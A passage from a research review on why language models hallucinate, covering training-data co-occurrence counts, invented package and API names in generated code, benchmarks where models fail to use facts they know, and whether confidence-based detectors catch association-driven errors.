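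In unfamiliar contexts, triggers containing half the tokens of the original prompt brought back the false output 42.5% of the time on average, compared with 27.5% for triggers from the best standard method of finding influential words. Across the prompts, false outputs tended to return more often when they appeared in a larger share of the Dolma documents containing the trigger (correlation 0.72). A linear relationship with that share accounts for about half the variation in the return rate.

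This connects real errors to real training text, but part of the correlation could arise because some false outputs, such as ordinary numbers, are common expressions. They would appear in many documents with any trigger, and a model would often produce them after any trigger. The correlation uses the plain share of documents, which does not correct for this, although the PMI-like score in Sun and colleagues' theory does.

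They also did not count how often the right answer appeared with the same trigger. Their result therefore shows that Olmo's false outputs tend to follow its training statistics, but not how many of those outputs appeared with the trigger more often than the right answer did.

In the 2024 overshadowing study, Zhang and colleagues looked up competing counts in Dolma for five of Olmo's errors. In one, a version of the Bengio error, Olmo listed men among outstanding female AI scientists. Dolma had 431 mentions on the male side and none on the female side. If that count is accurate, Dolma had no rarer statement for the common one to suppress, so the example fits guessing better than overshadowing.

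In another case, Olmo named Einstein when asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity. The counts were 11,365 and 7,265, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. The examples are five errors chosen by hand, with no correct answers for comparison, so they can't show whether larger ratios led to more errors.

### Models with unpublished training data

The developers of most leading models do not publish their training text, so outside researchers must use substitute counts or individual examples. Kang and Choi compared the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT (including a version based on GPT-4) with co-occurrence counts from the Pile. These models were also less accurate on pairs with low counts. Kang and Choi note that OpenAI did not train them on the Pile. The comparison also covers only whether the answers were right, not which wrong answers the models gave.

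In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) used Google's counts of phrases in books as a substitute for counts in the training data. They asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether one statement follows from another. Specific words often imply general ones, as "sprint" implies "run", and general words tend to be more common. Assuming that the rarer wording implies the more common one is therefore a useful rule of thumb, though it isn't logically valid. When the premise had the rarer wording, LLaMA-65B was 1.6 times as likely to accept a false inference, GPT-3.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and PaLM-540B was 2.0 times as likely.

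Memory had a slightly stronger influence. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to accept a false inference when they already judged its conclusion to be true. McKenna and colleagues found that simple statistics affected models far larger than GPT-J. But they counted only single phrases, so their results don't show whether wrong facts are the ones usually mentioned with the subject.

More recent work confirms that frequency still matters, at least in models researchers can run themselves. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradict what they had learned, such as "The capital of Poland is London". Models tended to stick to the memorised answer when the names were more frequent, although model families differed considerably.

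Most of the evidence about wrong answers from widely used chatbots consists of individual cases. In the 2025 overshadowing study, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly attributed a paper on scaling laws to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on the same topic. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o the web address of a research paper and asked for a summary. GPT-4o instead described the very famous paper that introduced the Adam training method. It gave the same title when they kept fragments of the address and replaced the rest of the prompt with random tokens. This is consistent with a strong association, but GPT-4o could not open the link, so it may also have been guessing a famous paper.

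Good evidence shows that co-occurrence counts in the training data influence the answers of small open models. A substantial minority of GPT-J's wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did, but we don't know how far that minority exceeds what a fair baseline would give. Current models are also trained to predict text, so the counts probably affect their answers too, but no published measurement gives the share of their wrong facts that appear with the subject more often than the correct ones.

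Counts from substitute text are unlikely to settle whether a current model's wrong facts are the ones usually mentioned with the subject. A substitute can rank famous names correctly, because any large collection of text will mention London more often than Detroit. But current models make most of their factual errors on obscure subjects, where the relevant count may be a few dozen documents and could easily differ from one collection to another. Only the developers, who have the actual training text, could repeat Kang and Choi's GPT-J analysis on a current model.

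## Whether invented packages and API calls follow from common usage

A program can check within seconds whether a package named by a coding assistant exists, so researchers have counted invented names in code on a much larger scale than false facts about people and places. But this check does not show whether an invented name is one that often appears with that kind of task, and few researchers have measured that.

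### Invented packages, functions and parameters

A *package* is a bundle of code that programmers can install and use in their own programs. It offers functions, most of which accept inputs called parameters. The functions and parameters available to outside programs form the package's *API* (application programming interface). A model may name a package that nobody has published, a function that a real package lacks, or a parameter that a real function does not accept.

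In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model passing "punctuation_pattern" to CountVectorizer, a real tool for counting words that has no such parameter. They found all three kinds of error, counted together with some wrong data types, in 8.1% to 40% of responses to tasks that required libraries (collections of ready-made code, usually distributed as packages).

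In another of their examples, a model passes the parameter "use_line_collection" to a function in the plotting library Matplotlib. Earlier versions accepted this parameter, but later ones do not. Old programs still call the function with it, so common usage is a likely cause of the error, and the model may not have invented the parameter.

Checking that a name exists also fails to catch real names used for the wrong purpose. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) reports that the model MiniMax-M2.7 recommended the package pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. That package exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool. Most of the studies below would count this answer as correct.

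### Errors on rarely used functions

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on frequency. It introduces CloudAPIBench, a test of 622 Python tasks that each require one particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt contains the code up to the point where the function's name should appear, with a comment describing what the function should do. A call is valid if its name and parameters fit the function's definition.

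Jain and colleagues counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. Every model they tested did much worse on rare functions. These are the shares of valid calls for the largest model in each family:

| Model | Over 100 occurrences | 11–100 occurrences | 0–10 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
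| Granite-Code-20B | 87.8% | 69.3% | 32.2% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.8% | 52.7% | 12.4% |

The StarCoder2 row is the strongest evidence because that model trained on The Stack v2. For GPT-4o, the counts are only a substitute for its unpublished training data. Frequency may not be the only cause. Rare functions are often new, and some have long names, such as "get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress", which give a model more chances to make a mistake. Jain and colleagues balanced the groups by the number of required parameters but describe no similar adjustment for the functions' age or the length of their names.

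In 53% to 59% of their failures on rare functions, these five models called a function that does not exist. In another 24% to 35%, they called the right function with the wrong parameters. Only 11% to 17% of failures were calls to a real function that does a different job.

Researchers could test whether those calls to real but unsuitable functions are association errors by comparing how common the wrong and right functions are. CodeGemma-7B once wrote "get_application_health" when the task required "get_deployed_application_health". The shorter name may well be more common in code, but Jain and colleagues did not publish counts for the wrong answers. CloudAPIBench shows that models make more errors when the right function is rare, but it does not show that they replace it with a more common one.

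One of the invented function names seems to come from the prompt rather than from common usage. The comment in the prompt read "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", and CodeGemma-7B called "get_latest_upgrade_details", which joins the comment's first four words. A model can produce a name this way even if nobody has written it before.

When Jain and colleagues added documentation to the prompt giving the right function's name and parameters, StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls rose from 41.8% to 86.8%, which suggests that the model had lacked this information. But the wrong documentation could displace a correct answer that a model would otherwise have given. When half of the added documentation failed to cover the right function, GPT-4o's share of valid calls to common functions fell from 93.7% to 54.6%. The override came from text in the prompt, not from common usage in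 the training data.

### Functions that a model cannot have seen

In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on 100 calls to public third-party libraries and 100 calls to functions specific to an internal Huawei project. The models made errors in 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the project-specific ones. These figures include misuse of real functions as well as invented names.

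The models had presumably never seen the internal project, so they had no stored fact for an association to override. A model may instead guess a name from common usage, as in an example from a different, public project. A Java class used "setReact" to change a value and "willReact" to read it. CodeLlama-7B, which had not seen the part of the project that defines the real name, wrote "getReact" for the reading function.

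Java programmers usually pair a "set" function with a "get" function, so "getReact" was a sensible guess for a model that lacked the real name. London is a sensible guess for a British musician's birthplace in the same way.

In another result from the Huawei project, the error rate for project-specific calls averaged 44% even when Chen and colleagues listed valid functions in the prompt. Missing information is a harder explanation to support here. The models may sometimes have followed common naming patterns instead of the list. But all four had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and they may simply have made poor use of the prompt.

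### Counting invented packages

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first very large count of invented packages, testing 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on Python and JavaScript tasks. According to Churilov's summary in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), an average of 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open models named packages that did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these were each invented by only one model.

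Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the earlier versions. It gives these shares of package references that were invented:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
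| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

Churilov found 104 invented package names that all five tested models produced. These names are a security risk because someone could publish harmful code under a name that models often suggest. Churilov did not test coding agents that can search for packages while they work.

Churilov's earlier versions counted some correct import names as invented packages, an error that matters for the question of common usage. A Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another, as when programmers install scikit-learn but write "import sklearn". The new version removes these names, checks the live registries and makes some smaller corrections, which together lower every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented references fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the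 296 removed were valid import names. The list of names common to all five models had also included 26 valid import names.

The correction makes the 2026 rates harder to compare with those from 2024. Churilov's earlier versions followed Spracklen and colleagues' method, so the 2024 rates probably also count some valid import names as invented packages. By that method, the 2026 models would score between 4.61% and 6.08%, close to the 2024 commercial average.

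Modules that come with a programming language cause a similar problem because they do not appear in the package registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models had an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python, and that counting these modules as inventions would raise it to 32.3%. Nearly a quarter of the apparent errors would then be real modules.

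### Four patterns in Rust

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, looked more closely at the names themselves. Rust is a programming language used for operating systems and browsers, among other things, and its packages are called crates. Across six models, Zheng and colleagues classed 22.23% of crate references as invented. They describe four patterns:

- **Modules treated as crates:** 45.47% of the errors used the name of a real module, usually from Rust's standard library, as if it were a separate crate.
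- **Overlap between models:** two models' sets of such module errors had an average Jaccard similarity (shared names divided by all names in either set) of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for other errors.
- **Near misses:** after removing the module errors, 86.48% of invented references were within five single-character edits of a real crate's name.
- **Names from elsewhere:** 38.9% of the invented names that occurred more than ten times, again without module errors, came from other languages or systems, such as "winuser" from Windows.

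The reported error rate is probably much too high. Five of the ten most frequent "invented crates" are "trefcell", "tu32", "ttcplistener", "thashset" and "tpoll". These are ordinary Rust names with a stray "t" in front, probably from the code for a tab character. The other five include "thread" and "duration". A correct Rust program can import the thread module from the standard library and then refer to it as "thread". Zheng and colleagues compared each extracted name with a list of crates, but they do not describe checking for such an import.

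They acknowledge that their program may mistake other names for crates. If it often did, the overlap between models would be unsurprising, because all models use the standard library. Some of the code counted as treating modules as crates may therefore be correct.

### Accepting a name from the user

Dasu and colleagues instead put the false name in the request. Their benchmark contains 270 coding requests that nobody could fulfil, because they name something that does not exist, contradict themselves or require something mathematically impossible. Seventeen open-weight models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer, for instance by correcting a misspelled name.

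The models accepted some kinds of false name far more often than others:

| What the request named | Responses that treated it as real |
|---|---|
| Plausible JavaScript package | 94% |
| Plausible Rust crate | 87% |
| Plausible Python package | 63% |
| Plausible Java API | 33% |
| Misspelled real package | 14% |

The rate on misspellings is likely low in part because the correct name is very similar and very common in training text, so a strong association helps the model correct the error. A plausible new name has no such obvious alternative. JavaScript's main registry also lists about 4.2 million packages, so it may be reasonable for a model to assume that a sensible JavaScript name exists, even if it has never seen it.

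Social expectations in the wording may also affect the rate. It was 64% when the request was for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language, although the tasks also differed. More importantly, the user supplied the false name, so the benchmark shows which names models accept, but not which ones they would produce unprompted.

In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) distinguish *induced* from *natural* package hallucinations. Across the 11 models they tested, induced hallucinations were nearly twice as frequent as natural ones, although they made relatively few attempts to induce them. They could not test whether the amount of training code in each language affected the hallucination rate, because they had no access to the composition of the training data.

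### Shared names and familiar parts

The overlap between models is the best evidence that invented names are not random. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all invented references. Five models would almost never produce the same random string, so they must have something in common.

Common usage in the training data could explain why different models invent the same names, but so could the prompts. All five models received the same tasks, and if a task asks for a tool that converts one format to another, several models may build the same name from the words of the request. Churilov could not determine whether overlap between models came from shared training data or from similar naming habits. A wrong name in a popular tutorial could also spread to every model trained on it. The models would then be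 repeating a mistake in the data, which is an association error only if the wrong name is also more common than the right one.

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined code from real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT and found that most invented module names occurred only once. Of 1,984 different Python module names, 285 were invented, and 210 of those occurred once. Names that appeared in hundreds of pieces of code were never invented. The counts come from ChatGPT's output, not its training data, but they fit the view that models guess when they lack a suitable name. They also fit the view that invented names come from word associations, since different requests contain different words, which could trigger different names.

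Resemblance to real names is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a real package. Within two edits, the count rises to 81, but Churilov considers this looser match almost meaningless because the registries contain so many names. The Rust study allows five edits, which is enough to turn any five-letter word into any five-letter crate name. Without a comparison with other made-up names of the same length, the 86% figure does not show that models stay unusually close to real crates.

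Familiar parts are not strong evidence either. Programmers name new packages by combining a format, a task and a common ending, so a model that had learned only how people name packages would produce similar names, which would reflect common usage in a broad sense. The parts would show an effect of co-occurrence with the task only if they were more typical of that task than the parts of other plausible names.

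### Import names in install commands

Confusion between import names and package names is a clearer case. Nearly every program that uses scikit-learn contains "sklearn", whereas "scikit-learn" appears mainly in installation instructions and documentation. A model that relied on how often each name appears with the subject would tend to produce the import name, even in a command that requires the package name. If no package with the import name existed, this would be an association error in the strict sense. The model might still give the correct package name when asked directly.

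Churilov suggests this mechanism for some of the shared names, along with a tendency to extend naming conventions too far. The JavaScript framework Ember illustrates both. Ember programs import modules with names such as "@ember/service", but these modules are part of Ember's main package, not separate packages. Four Ember names account for 148 of the 209 references to JavaScript names that all five models invented. But the correction for import names covered only Python, so some of these references may be valid imports in Ember programs.

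Churilov does not report how many of the remaining errors are import names in install commands. That count would isolate errors in which the wrong name is almost certainly more common than the right one. The evidence suggests that invented names generally result from a combination of missing knowledge and common naming habits. It gives little reason to think that an association usually overrides a name the model could otherwise have produced.

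### How to test the effect of common usage

StarCoder2 would suit a decisive study because its training code is public. Researchers could give it many coding tasks, collect the wrong package, function and parameter names it produces, and search The Stack v2 for each one. For each exact match, they could count how often the wrong name and the right name appear in files for the same kind of task. They would need to include names from old versions and private projects, which may no longer exist in any registry but were real when somebody wrote the code.

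If an invented name never occurs in the training data, researchers could split it into parts and calculate each part's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the task. They would need to exclude parts the model could have copied from the prompt, then compare the result with that for unused names of the same length whose parts are equally common overall. A higher PMI for the model's inventions would show that they follow usage for the particular task, and not just general naming habits.

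This comparison would still not distinguish an override from a well-informed guess. To do that, researchers could train two copies of a small model on artificial libraries. In one copy's training data, 95% of "set" functions would have a matching "get" function, compared with 50% in the other's. Both datasets would contain the same exceptions, like "willReact", with some appearing once and others a thousand times. The rest of the code in the datasets would have to be the same.

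The copy with the stronger convention should write more false "get" names for exceptions it has not learned. It should also write more of them for exceptions it can reliably produce in other prompts, but only if convention overrides knowledge. The researchers could then repeat the test with import names and package names, varying how often each appears while keeping the installation instructions correct.

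## Whether the model had the right answer available

If a model states a fact correctly in one conversation and contradicts it in another, missing knowledge cannot be the whole cause of the error. Researchers have looked for such cases by asking about the fact separately, rewording questions, and searching models' internal states for the answer.

### Choosing between two similar scientists

The theorem about competing paths in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* implies that models make errors on facts they know. The paper tests for these errors with a benchmark called TrapQA. Its larger part, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions. To build it, Hu and colleagues took the profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages and picked out the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both people, then added a fact that rules one of them out.

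One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, Hu and colleagues used two yes-or-no questions, called probes, to ask the models whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. The models could not search the web.

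| Model and setting | Error rate | Errors with both probes right | Errors with both probes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 60.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 36.3% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 55.1% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 45.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 80.4% | 0% |
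| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 57.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 53.0% | 2.7% |

The eight configurations made 3,088 errors. The models had answered both probes correctly in 56% of these, only one in 42% and neither in 2.5%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare two people once the facts were in the prompt.

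Guessing on both probes explains little of the 56%, even though yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. The correct answers to a pair of probes are always one "yes" and one "no", so a model with no relevant knowledge should get both wrong about as often as it gets both right. Subtracting the 2.5% leaves about 53% of errors in which the model apparently had at least one of the deciding facts, and one is enough to choose between two people. It is less clear how often a model had both. If models that knew one fact guessed the other at random, the same counts would mean that they knew both in only 16% of errors.

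A probe may also cue the fact, since a model might answer "yes" about Einstein merely because his name and the prize often appear together. That objection is weaker here than usual because the main question also names both scientists and the prize, so any association that helped with the probe was available there too. The main question also includes the shared description and requires the model to work out which person the decisive fact excludes.

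Longer reasoning also recovered many answers without supplying outside facts. Claude's errors fell from 699 to 182 and DeepSeek's from 1,089 to 309, but GPT-5.2 improved only slightly and Gemini got slightly worse.

These results show that models often fail to use facts they can state, but determining whether co-occurrence is the reason would require the models' training data.

### The car wash and other everyday choices

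The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away comes from a February 2026 post on Mastodon. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told the post's author to walk. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, cite a follow-up test in which only 5 of 53 models answered correctly every time.

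The question requires no obscure knowledge. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer, driving, in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it did so in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. The model could give the right answer, but the surrounding text affected whether it did.

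Li and colleagues measured the competition between the two cues directly. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models and recorded how strongly each model favoured "walk" over "drive". For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. The results roughly followed a simple sum:

preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the coffee shop − a constant

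The constant reflects the need to bring the car. This need influenced the models, but at short distances the preference for walking was stronger. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. This is good evidence of an override, because the deciding information had a measurable effect but was outweighed at short distances. The pattern also resembles the additive account of Sun and colleagues, although nobody has checked whether the preference for walking comes from co-occurrence counts.

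The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but it only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. It could therefore give the right answer without relying much on the need to bring the car. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a test of 100 paired situations. In each pair, a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removed the hidden requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 was right almost every time the requirement applied, but in 18% of trials it still acted as if the requirement applied after the edit removed it.

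The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices of this kind, based on word associations collected from people. In one, a payroll office scans receipts, while a toll agency needs the original for a refund. The user asks whether to give payroll the original or a copy. The right answer is a copy, but one model chose the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on 3.6% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat on 36.4%.

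Missing facts can explain few of these errors, because the prompt contains the information needed to answer correctly. But the correct answers to some of the questions are debatable. One question asks how to tell a lighting operator about a spare cable during a live show, and speaking to the operator in person counts as an error.

### Errors that a rewording cures

Rewording a question tests whether a model can produce the answer without choosing from a list. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded trivia and other factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered incorrectly. They tried up to 30 rewordings of each question, with several instructions and sampling settings.

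Their definition of confabulation is narrower than the usual one. They count a confident false statement as confabulation only if the model also answers wrongly and confidently under every rewording and setting. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people who know the story of Noah answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark.

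| Instructions tried | Right under some rewording | Always wrong, never in doubt | Never right, sometimes in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Also one inviting "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

About a third of the errors persisted through every rewording. For most of these, the models expressed doubt at least once when the instructions invited it, as one would expect if they had been guessing.

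The 62% probably overstates how often the models had the answer. A question counts if the model gets it right under even one rewording, and Llama answered the typical question in this group correctly under only 13% of rewordings and Gemma under 17%, or about four or five in 30. A guess with a 5% chance of being right would succeed at least once in 30 independent tries 79% of the time. Rewordings are not independent tries, so the real effect of luck is smaller, but Kim and colleagues do not subtract it. The 62% could also be too low, because further rewordings might produce correct answers to some of the remaining third.

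### Right answers in a model's internal states

A language model processes text in layers, and only the last layer's output determines the next token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for right answers in the earlier layers of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each question a model got wrong, they tested whether the first token of the right answer scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question.

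They used three methods to decode the layers. Each found the right token in 23% to 43% of errors, depending on the model, but all three agreed in only 10% to 16%. A control decoder, trained on random labels, found it in 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance. The decoder trained on the real labels did better than this control by 14 to 21 percentage points. The layers therefore contain a trace of the right answer in some errors, but in these models it is detectable in only a minority.

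Ruscio and Thompson also edited the models' final internal state. When they raised the right token's support to the level typical of correct answers, the models chose that token in 83% to 92% of errors but completed the full answer correctly in only 30% to 38%. Because the researchers had to supply the right token, this edit cannot show that the models already had the answer.

Two other edits test the override view more directly. Lowering the support for the wrong token to a typical level fixed only 3% to 8% of errors, and removing a component linked to word frequency fixed 2% to 5%. If one strong wrong token had been overriding a well-supported right answer, weakening that token should have fixed more errors. In most of these errors, the right answer itself seems to have had too little support.

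The clearest evidence that a model had the answer comes from questions it answered correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such cases per model. When they copied the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, the first token became correct in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. The model must have contained support for the right answer, since only the format had changed. But these cases made up at most 9% of the 500 questions they searched per model.

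### Subtracting the common association

If shared wording suppresses a fact, weakening the influence of that wording should bring the fact back. Zhang and colleagues tried this in their 2025 study of knowledge overshadowing with a method called CoDA, which requires no further training. It hides words of the prompt in turn to find one that the model is neglecting. It then rescores the possible next tokens:

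score = log P(token | full prompt) − log P(token | prompt with the neglected word hidden)

Suppose a user asks for a female researcher in deep learning. The model gives Yoshua Bengio a probability of 0.30 with the full prompt and 0.40 when "female" is hidden. For Fei-Fei Li, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02. Ordinary decoding picks Bengio. CoDA divides the first probability by the second, which gives 0.75 for Bengio and 5 for Li, and picks Li. To avoid picking implausible tokens, it considers only those with at least 1% of the top token's probability.

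Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two older models. These are the shares of exactly correct answers before and after:

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8% → 41.9% | 31.3% → 42.5% |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5% → 26.8% | 12.6% → 27.7% |
| Overshadow, dates | 41.4% → 65.0% | 39.5% → 61.2% |
| Overshadow, synthetic statements | 20.8% → 46.8% | 21.6% → 49.5% |

In MemoTrap, a model must end a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word, and NQ-Swap changes the answer in a passage that the model must read. Both tests measure whether a model follows its prompt, so they reveal little about stored facts. The Overshadow tests are more relevant because the model has to recall what it learned in training. CoDA removed between a third and two-fifths of the errors on these tests. It adds no facts, so the models must already have had some support for those answers. Zhang and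 colleagues built the tests to produce overshadowing, so the results do not show how common it is elsewhere.

CoDA succeeded where Ruscio and Thompson's removal of the frequency component mostly failed. The two were tested on different questions, but a plausible reason is that CoDA subtracts the preference created by the rest of the prompt, while their edit subtracts a general preference for common words. That would fit the Scientist QA finding that specific links mislead models more than fame does.

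### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Recognising an answer takes less stored information than producing it, as Guo and Li's theorem implies. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues compared the two abilities in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Some questions reversed the usual direction of a fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs. Models recognised the right answer equally well for direct and reversed questions, but produced it less often for reversed ones.

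Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact and having it supply the missing answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models supplied the answer for 95% to 98% of the facts. Without extended thinking, however, they could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of facts when asked four questions about each, two direct and two reversed. With thinking, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall without it.

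The passages average more than 100 words, so they are a strong cue and may have helped the models infer some of the answers. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Their results also suggest that a model may store a fact but need a particular cue to retrieve it, even when there is no competing answer. Neither main explanation covers this cause well.

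### How many errors each cause explains

Scientist QA allows a rough estimate of how many errors come from missing knowledge. If each model's error rate on all questions matched its rate on questions where it answered both probes correctly, errors would fall by 7% for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, by 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high thinking, and by 23% across all eight configurations. By this estimate, missing facts account for about a quarter of the errors, and failure to use available facts accounts for the rest.

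The true share of errors due to missing facts would be larger than estimated if the model guessed some probe answers correctly, and smaller if the questions with failed probes were also harder in other ways. In the rewording study, about a third of the errors persisted under every rewording.

Neither figure applies to factual errors in general, because Scientist QA covers people with Wikipedia pages, whose main prizes and posts are well documented. Missing knowledge probably explains far more errors about obscure subjects, as GPT-5-mini's mostly wrong guesses on SimpleQA suggest.

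The three-quarters figure is also an upper limit on the share of errors caused by association, since it includes mistakes in handling words like "never" and cases where the model needed a better cue to retrieve a fact. No study has separated these causes. The car-wash measurements and CoDA show that a competing association can suppress an available answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

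A model with public training data, such as Olmo, would allow a better estimate. Researchers could first ask questions without naming candidate answers and keep the facts that the model produces reliably. They could then make two versions of each question, each with a true but irrelevant detail added. The two details would be equally long and equally common in the training data, but only one would often appear there with a particular wrong answer. The difference in error rates between the versions would measure the effect of that association on facts the model has. Errors common to both versions would reflect the added length or a failure of retrieval.

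## Whether confidence gives these errors away

Users rarely know whether a model had the right answer available, but developers can measure how confident it was in the answer it gave. If false answers reliably came with low confidence, a model could decline to answer whenever its confidence was too low. Kalai and colleagues' penalty scoring rewards this behaviour.

Errors from weak knowledge should be fairly easy to catch this way. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston. It may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", but many other cities are about as plausible, so its answers should vary from run to run, as the guessed birthdays did. But Barack Obama's name appears very often with Chicago. A model that relies on this association may give "Chicago"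 a high probability as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu.

### The surname experiment

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, researchers at Tsinghua University controlled the strength of an association directly. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Half of these people appeared in the training text, each described in 50 different wordings. Every surname had a usual value for certain attributes, much as surnames ending in "-kov" often go with Russian birthplaces. With probability ρ a person received the surname's usual value, and otherwise a random one. With n possible values, this gives:

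P(person has the surname's usual value) = ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Suppose there are 200 cities. If ρ is 0, the surname doesn't help, and the best guess of an unfamiliar person's city is right 0.5% of the time. If ρ is 0.9, guessing the surname's usual city is right about 90% of the time.

The researchers trained small models of the GPT-2 type on this text. They then changed the middle names of 2,000 people to create new people whom the models had never seen, and asked for the birthplaces of both the original and the new people. Several detectors tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart:

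- **Perplexity** is low when the model gave each token of its answer a high probability.
- **Entropy** is high when the model spread its probability over many possible tokens. One version averages it over a short stretch of text.
- **Attention scores** summarise how the model combined information from different tokens, in a number that tends to be higher for hallucinations.
- **Linear probes** are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to recognise hallucinations in a model's internal states.

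The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right answer. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were of little use at 0.9. The same happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model that the researchers trained further on the invented people. As ρ rose, the models also gave the surname's usual city more often. In a variant that tied the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about, perplexity's AUROC started at about 1 and collapsed as the link grew stronger.

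These errors are guesses, because the training text contained no right answer for the association to override. The experiment therefore shows that a guess can look as confident as a memory when the context favours one answer. The test is also unusually hard for the detectors. If nine in ten people with a surname were born in one city, a calibrated model should give that city a probability of about 0.9 for an unfamiliar person with that surname. The test counts this answer as a hallucination because the person does not exist, although it would usually be right for a real stranger. The detectors failed to separate memories from well-founded guesses, which is a different task from separating true answers from false ones.

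### Training the models to refuse

The researchers also tried refusal training, in which they added fine-tuning questions about unfamiliar people for which the correct response was "I don't know". They then tested the models on 5,000 people from the training text and 5,000 new people with similar names.

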